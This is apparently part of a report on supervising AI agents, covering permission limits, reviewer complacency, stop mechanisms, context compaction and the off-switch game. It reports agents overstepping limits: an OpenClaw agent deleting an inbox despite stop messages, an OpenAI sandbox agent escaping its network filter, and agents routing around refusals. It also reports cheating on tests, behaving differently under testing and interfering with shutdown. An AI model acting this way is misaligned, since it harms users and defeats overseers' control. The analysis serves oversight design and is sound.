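A permission rests on what the manager knew when granting it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list changes that can make this knowledge out of date. Applied to the purchasing agent, with errors added, the list looks like this:

| Change | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent buys timber of the wrong thickness | Approve each timber order again, but leave screws alone |
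| New model | The provider replaces the model | Suspend permissions for orders that nobody can undo, and compare the new model's choices on old orders |
| New tool | The agent gets a company payment card | Approve each use of the card |
| New domain | The firm starts buying upholstery foam | Approve each foam order |
| New phase | The agent moves from drafting orders to sending them | Check that the permission covers sending |
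| New helper | The agent passes some orders to a second agent | Give the helper only the permission it needs |

A change of phase is easy to miss because the model and its tools stay the same, and only the consequences of the next action differ. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed, and that this authority should shrink when the evidence supporting it weakens or no longer applies.

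Zhang and Zhang also separate the permission an agent has now from a ceiling that the user fixes at the start:

active permission = proposed permission ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only what appears in both remains. If the manager sets a ceiling of €5,000 an order, the active limit can fall to zero at any time and rise again with good evidence, but only a new decision by the manager can take it above €5,000, however good the agent's record. The agent often produces the evidence itself, for example by reporting that its orders went well, so it shouldn't be able to raise its own ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if every relevant action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that correctly recognises each action's effects. The proof doesn't cover whether actions below the ceiling are wise.

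For ordinary mistakes, it is better to base the decision to withdraw an agent's permission on its error rate than on any single error. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of orders, a rule that withdraws permission after any mistake has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 orders. Withdrawing permission brings back the approval requests and the fatigue they cause. But a single order from a supplier the manager has ruled out is reason enough to withdraw permission, because the agent has broken a stated limit.

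Suspending a permission is also different from withdrawing it. The broad rules that Claude Code's auto mode suspends stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The manager also has to make clear how much a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. If the manager withdraws permission to buy from one supplier, the agent might buy that supplier's wood through a reseller unless the manager rules that out too.

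### How Claude Code users widened permission

The most detailed figures on how people do this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses whole sessions from Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming, and tool calls from thousands of customers' agents on Anthropic's public API. It treats each API call separately because Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run. Claude assigned most of the labels, such as why a session stopped or how risky an action was.

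People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, where the user approves nothing by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

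The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause.

The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

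| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
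| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the developer interface, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

The 73% is an upper limit because Anthropic's hand check of a sample found that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls takes eight irreversible actions. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some of the riskiest were probably tests, so neither figure is a good guide to purchasing. The study also covers only one provider over a few months. Only frequent users reach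 750 sessions, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who keeps using the product.

Later reports from Anthropic add related data but don't repeat the comparison. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from someone who seemed new to the subject led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Auto mode has since become the default for many users, so newer approval figures won't be directly comparable with earlier ones.

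### Skilled monitoring or growing complacency

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits figures from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled. In an earlier survey, more than half of its engineers and researchers said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work (Anthropic, 2025), which doesn't suggest blind trust.

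The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. The Decoder, a technology news site, said experienced users did not intervene much more often. Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. If a new user's turn has five actions and an experienced user's has 12, then interrupting 5% and 9% of turns works out to about 1 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions, respectively. This is only an illustration, because those turn lengths come from the June figures for novices and experts, which compare people by subject knowledge rather than by time using Claude Code. But the rise could disappear after accounting for turn length. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes.

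Other evidence points towards complacency. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the changes in how people reviewed agents' code better than justified trust does. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and the agents received updates during the study.

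Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked at the wording of the comments in the same data and found that they remained as varied, technical and actionable as before. We would expect fewer comments of the same quality if the code had fewer faults, but the same pattern might appear if reviewers noticed only the obvious faults.

Experiments are better at showing what people miss. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had used agents more were no better at finding hidden defects, but more skilled programmers were. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a failure makes people alert only briefly. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session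 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that people check each request less carefully as requests accumulate. They don't show whether experienced users make up for this by monitoring well. Someone who ignores harmless prompts but watches for an unexpected deletion may be using their attention sensibly.

Approval rates can't settle the question. Suppose 10% of an agent's orders are wrong, and the manager catches 80% of those and never rejects a good order. The manager then approves 92% of orders. A year later the approval rate is 96%, which could have happened in two ways:

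| What changed | Wrong orders | Share the manager catches | Approval rate | Wrong orders that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| The manager stopped looking | 10% | 40% | 96% | 6% |

To tell these apart, a firm has to measure the agent's errors and the manager's attention separately. It can estimate how often the agent is wrong by having someone other than the manager check a random sample of finished orders, including those nobody reviewed. It can measure the manager's attention by planting errors of constant difficulty and counting how many the manager catches. If people catch as many after 750 sessions as after 50, the skilled-monitoring interpretation is right. The firm should also plant errors in work that runs without approval, because that is where experienced users are supposed to step in.

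### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has placed 300 orders and nobody has found a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 1%. For n clean cases:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

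*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that control simulated robots. At a lower confidence level of 90%, about 45 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below 5%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If a reviewer catches a share d of errors, the record only limits the rate of errors that the reviewer notices, which is d × p. The limit on p itself is therefore 1/d times as high, or about 2.2 times as high for a reviewer who catches 45% of errors:

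| Cases with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

These limits are cautious, and the true rate may be much lower, but they show how slowly a small firm can gather evidence. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the agent can act alone when its error rate is below 10%. A perfect reviewer could establish this after 29 clean timber orders, about a month's worth at most. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the rate has to be below 1%, and establishing that takes 299 clean orders, or more than ten months. A reviewer who catches 45% of errors would need 665 orders to establish the same 1% limit, which would take nearly two years.

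Better checking can therefore be worth more than a longer record. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) points out that researchers find considerably more side effects when they actively check for them, for example with checklists. Some errors also take time to appear, so a record that ends at delivery won't include hinges that fail after three months.

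Before adopting a rule for which work can skip review, a firm can also test it. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts check a set of pilot answers, and the method picks the rule that releases the most answers without review while keeping their error rate below a chosen limit. The experts have to check answers that the rule would release, because accuracy on other answers could be quite different.

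### Why the next orders may be different

An agent that makes rare, severe errors can easily have a clean record. Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs €20,000. The chance of seeing no such mistake in 300 orders is 74%, yet these mistakes cost an average of €20 per order, probably more than a few minutes of review would cost. In this case, a cap on order size protects the firm better than a longer record would.

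Risk also accumulates with use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers tests in which an agent fails every attempt at each stage of a risky task. These results describe single attempts, but an agent in use may make many attempts and keep its progress between them.

If 280 of the 300 orders were for screws and 20 for timber, the record for timber covers only those 20, and the limit on its error rate is about 14%. Repeated orders also count for less. If the 300 orders were 30 orders that the agent copied ten times each, they are closer to 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%. A new model starts its own record, which the firm can build faster by running old orders through the model without sending them.

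The formula holds only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking. If the agent can tell when it is being tested and is more careful during tests, its error rate in tests may be close to zero regardless of its rate in real use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. The same problem arises when the agent can tell that an order is waiting for approval.

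The manager can reduce this problem by letting orders run and then checking a random one in ten, with no advance sign of which will be checked. The checked orders then come from the same conditions as the rest. At 300 orders a month, it would take ten months to check 300. Even then, the manager can't tell from the sample how the model would behave in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, such as its first chance to spend the whole budget at once.

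## Interrupting, correcting and stopping a running agent

The furniture maker's manager halted the agent after seeing three orders for the same varnish on 17 June, but other work may have been under way. Suppose two more varnish orders were waiting to go out, a sub-agent (a helper given part of the agent's job) was negotiating with a haulier, and a scheduled job reordered screws every Monday. A button that ends only the main agent's session could let all of these continue.

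A person can intervene in five ways, each with its own demands on the software.

| Intervention | Effect | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work halts and can continue later | A check before every action, and a saved state |
| Redirect | Work continues under new instructions | A way to cancel actions planned under the old ones |
| Revoke access | The agent runs on but can't use certain tools or accounts | Credentials that the firm can cancel |
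| Stop | The run ends for good | A list of everything the run has started |
| Undo | The firm reverses what the agent did | A record of each action and a way to reverse it |

### What each intervention has to reach

The harness has to check for a pause request immediately before each tool call. A model can plan several calls in one step, so if the harness checks only between steps, both waiting varnish orders may go out after the manager presses the pause button. The same check has to cover the sub-agent and the Monday job. If the pause comes while an order is being placed, the harness should find out whether the supplier accepted the order before saving the agent's state.

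Redirecting suits an agent that is doing mostly the right thing. Suppose the manager writes, "Use water-based varnish from now on." The waiting orders still name the old varnish, and the sub-agent still has its old brief. The harness can solve this by numbering each version of the instructions and refusing any action planned under an earlier version. Redirecting still depends on the model following the new instruction, so it is a poor choice for an agent that has just ignored one.

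Revoking access works whatever the agent tries, because the supplier's system refuses the order. The manager has to cancel every copy of the password or key, including any that the agent gave to its helper. Giving each agent its own credentials makes this easier. Some services accept a temporary key until it expires without checking whether the firm has cancelled it, so revocation can take effect late.

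Many harnesses restart interrupted work automatically, which is useful after a power cut but not after a deliberate stop. To stop the run for good, the harness has to record the stop where the restart code will check it, and delete the Monday job. Revoking access before shutting down the processes is safest, because anything left running then can't place orders. An abrupt stop can do damage, for example if the agent has cancelled one delivery but not yet booked its replacement.

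Undoing an action is the hardest, because it often depends on other people. The firm can restore its own stock records from a backup. It can cancel a varnish order that hasn't shipped, but it may have to pay to return one that has. It can't reverse a sent email. Each reversal is a new action that takes time or money, and some may need approval.

Holding outgoing orders for 15 minutes would give the manager time to cancel them for free. The delay matters little for varnish, but a timber quote could expire in the meantime.

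### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The manager can't press any of these buttons while asleep. A spending limit works without them, and it puts a ceiling on the damage:

largest loss = spending limit per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until the agent stops)

Suppose the limit is €500 an hour, the manager notices a mistake after two hours, and stopping the agent takes another two and a half. The firm can lose up to €2,250. If stopping took one minute, it could lose about €1,008. Reducing the loss much further would require a lower limit or faster detection.

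All the agents have to share one spending limit. Suppose €1,000 of the June budget remains and three sub-agents each plan to spend €800. If all three check the balance before any of them pays, the firm spends €2,400. The harness can prevent this by reserving the money before it sends an order and releasing it if the order fails.

A permission can also expire unless a person renews it. If permission to buy timber ends at 18:00 each day and the manager falls ill, the agent loses it that evening without anyone having to act. A permission with no expiry would stay in force until somebody remembered to withdraw it. But a forgotten renewal also stops useful work, and a manager who renews every morning out of habit isn't checking anything. The renewal period could vary by item, perhaps daily for timber and monthly for screws.

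The firm can combine a long-lived permission with short-lived keys. The manager renews the permission each week, and while it is valid, the harness issues keys that last 15 minutes. If the manager withdraws the permission, the harness issues no more keys. Even a service that never checks for cancelled keys will stop accepting the agent's requests within 15 minutes. The agent must not be able to renew the permission itself.

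### How an instruction can disappear

A limit stated only in the conversation can be lost during a long run. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history nears that size, the harness typically has a model summarise it and continues from the summary alone, a process developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent continues without that rule.

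This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in the incident Yan recounts of an agent deleting a researcher's emails. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an agent that can run on a user's own computer, to an inbox and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Goldman's *Fortune* report, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), confirms the main points from Yue's public account. The agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one it lost the original instruction and deleted the entire inbox.

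The compaction explanation comes from Yue, who wrote in a post quoted by Willison that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. *Fortune* doesn't mention this. Between 18:01 and 18:03, Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept executing commands, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the process.

The exact damage and cause are less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction beforehand but may have missed one.

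Experiments in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) make the explanation plausible. They recreated the situation with a simulated user who never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. With the instruction added again, it still deleted emails in 13. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email.

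Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. No model broke a rule while the full history was visible, but after compaction replaced the history with a summary, they broke one in 30% of runs. Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against things that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing secrets. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so an ordinary harness may lose fewer rules.

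Longer summaries don't solve the problem, though. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a popular coding harness whose prompt explicitly asked the model to preserve constraints. Each software task had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two. The loss grows because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Across all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

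Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries omitted 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, a purchasing agent might remember to buy hinges but forget which supplier the manager had ruled out.

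A firm that measures only finished work could easily miss this, because earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of the two models with large context windows. But the lost rules didn't explain why agents started cheating in these tests, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

One remedy is to keep the rules out of the text that the harness summarises. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness keeps in full. Adding the exact rule back after every compaction also reduced violations to zero in the main test, using about 47 tokens.

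A preserved rule is only text, so the model can still disregard it, as the 13 deletions after a reminder show. If the email account doesn't give the agent permission to delete, a bad summary can't change that. Nor can a bad summary override the furniture maker's €2,000 approval rule if the harness enforces it. The firm should keep hard limits outside the conversation and use preserved text for rules that software can't enforce.

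### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

Yue's messages to the agent had the same weakness, because they were also text for the model to read. A stop button has to act on the harness, the agent's credentials or the computer it runs on, and it has to work even when something else has failed.

In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down manually nearly two and a half hours after that.

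OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers the company's research workloads, including agents in training and evaluation. If the system goes down, model output stops too. As with a permission that expires unless renewed, a failure ends the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem or agree on what to do. Most of the delay in September came after a person had acknowledged the alert. Halting a model's output doesn't recall messages it has already sent. The system is also for OpenAI's research jobs, so it doesn't give the furniture maker a way to stop an agent.

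Deciding when to stop an agent is harder on long runs because each action may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI argues that monitoring individual actions isn't enough to track an agent's intent over a run that lasts for days. For example, an agent could place three varnish orders that each pass a permission check, and only someone who sees all three would have reason to halt it.

### The off-switch game

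Outside controls are less dependable if an agent has a reason to work around them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would have a reason not to work around them. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

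Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who is wrong a quarter of the time | 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−20) | 2.5 |

A perfect judge allows good actions and prevents bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a judge is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision shows whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

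With the fallible judge, the result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting but only 7.5 from deferring, because the judge will wrongly stop it a quarter of the time, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Disabling the switch can be right if the robot does know better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

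Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution either, because it would fail to recognise useful actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game's results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. But the original game has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

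### Wrong beliefs and fallible people

The robot's incentive to defer depends on its beliefs being roughly right. With the judge who is wrong a quarter of the time, the robot should defer if it gives the good outcome a probability between 0.40 and about 0.86. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.90 when it is really 0.60. It expects 7 from acting and 6.25 from deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are −2 for acting and 2.5 for deferring. Language models are overconfident about their own work, so this kind of error is a realistic worry.

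Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases where a programmer's error in the robot's model of what people value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The same error can lead the robot to misjudge an action and reject correction. Carey suggests looking for designs that rely on fewer things being right, for example only one small module that developers have verified. A harness that can cut off the agent's access regardless of the model's judgment is close to this idea, and it is much easier to check than the model's values.

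People's mistakes are an argument against complete obedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences can do better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person, and a missing consideration can easily reverse the result. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks the manager cares only about price and delivery time. The manager orders oak that costs more and arrives later, because a customer requires certified timber. No weighting of price against time can explain this order, so an agent that acted on its own model would treat it as a mistake and buy the cheaper, faster oak. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits relevant considerations obeys too little, while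 one whose model adds irrelevant considerations obeys more. They recommend that designers err towards obedience until robots' models are better.

An agent has more reason to obey a stop order than an order about a purchase, because stopping usually does less harm than a wrong action and the manager can restart the agent later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a designer can't guarantee safe shutdown by making it part of a single score for the agent's work, since enough reward for the task could outweigh it. The paper proposes separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, so that the agent considers the task only after the safety objectives have ruled out options such as disabling its off switch.

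These models describe agents that calculate expected values, and language models may not decide this way. In experiments, language models have usually stopped when told to, but some have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

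The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The furniture maker's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens the firm's job applicants would be.

Article 14 requires oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so agents can still work alone for hours. The requirement for a safe state is more useful than a stop button alone, because it covers work left half-finished, such as a delivery, as well as the running process.

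American proposals focus on an off switch for AI systems. Stan reports that one bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down, while another would leave control of the switch with the companies. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, partly because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on oversight that, according to the available evidence, people can't do well. The policies can then make matters worse, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier avoid blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit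 both to public review before adopting the system.

The experiments on approval screens support Green's main point, because reviewers who saw only a short description missed many unsafe requests. A firm could comply with a rule that only required someone to click "approve" and still gain little protection. But reviewers with fuller information did much better, so the evidence favours testing oversight more than abandoning it.

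### Who answers for an approval

Anthropic similarly argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the important thing is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The high approval rates for Claude Code's prompts and the errors of tired reviewers support this. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells agents that are more useful with fewer interruptions.

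There is still a good case for mandating some approvals. Intervening after an irrecoverable payment is too late, so a check is useful only beforehand. An inspector can also verify more easily that someone approved a payment than that someone was "in a position to intervene". And without a mandate, a firm may drop a check that protects outsiders, such as job applicants, because the firm itself suffers little from a mistake.

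The two positions are compatible if the mandate is narrow. At the rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample, a rule covering only irreversible actions would require about eight approvals per 1,000 tool calls, few enough for a reviewer to read each request properly. For the remaining calls, a regulator could require the firm to show that its stop button works and that its reviewers catch planted errors.

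Mandated approvals can also put the blame on the wrong person. For example, an approver who saw only the filename report.csv had little chance of finding the forbidden invoice rows inside it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

It is fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have changed. The developer should answer for a stop button that doesn't work or a screen that hides an action's consequences, and the firm for giving one reviewer 300 requests a day. The reviewer should answer for carelessly approving something they had the time, information and authority to refuse. To tell these cases apart afterwards, the harness has to record what the reviewer saw, how long the request was open and how many others were waiting, as well as who approved it.
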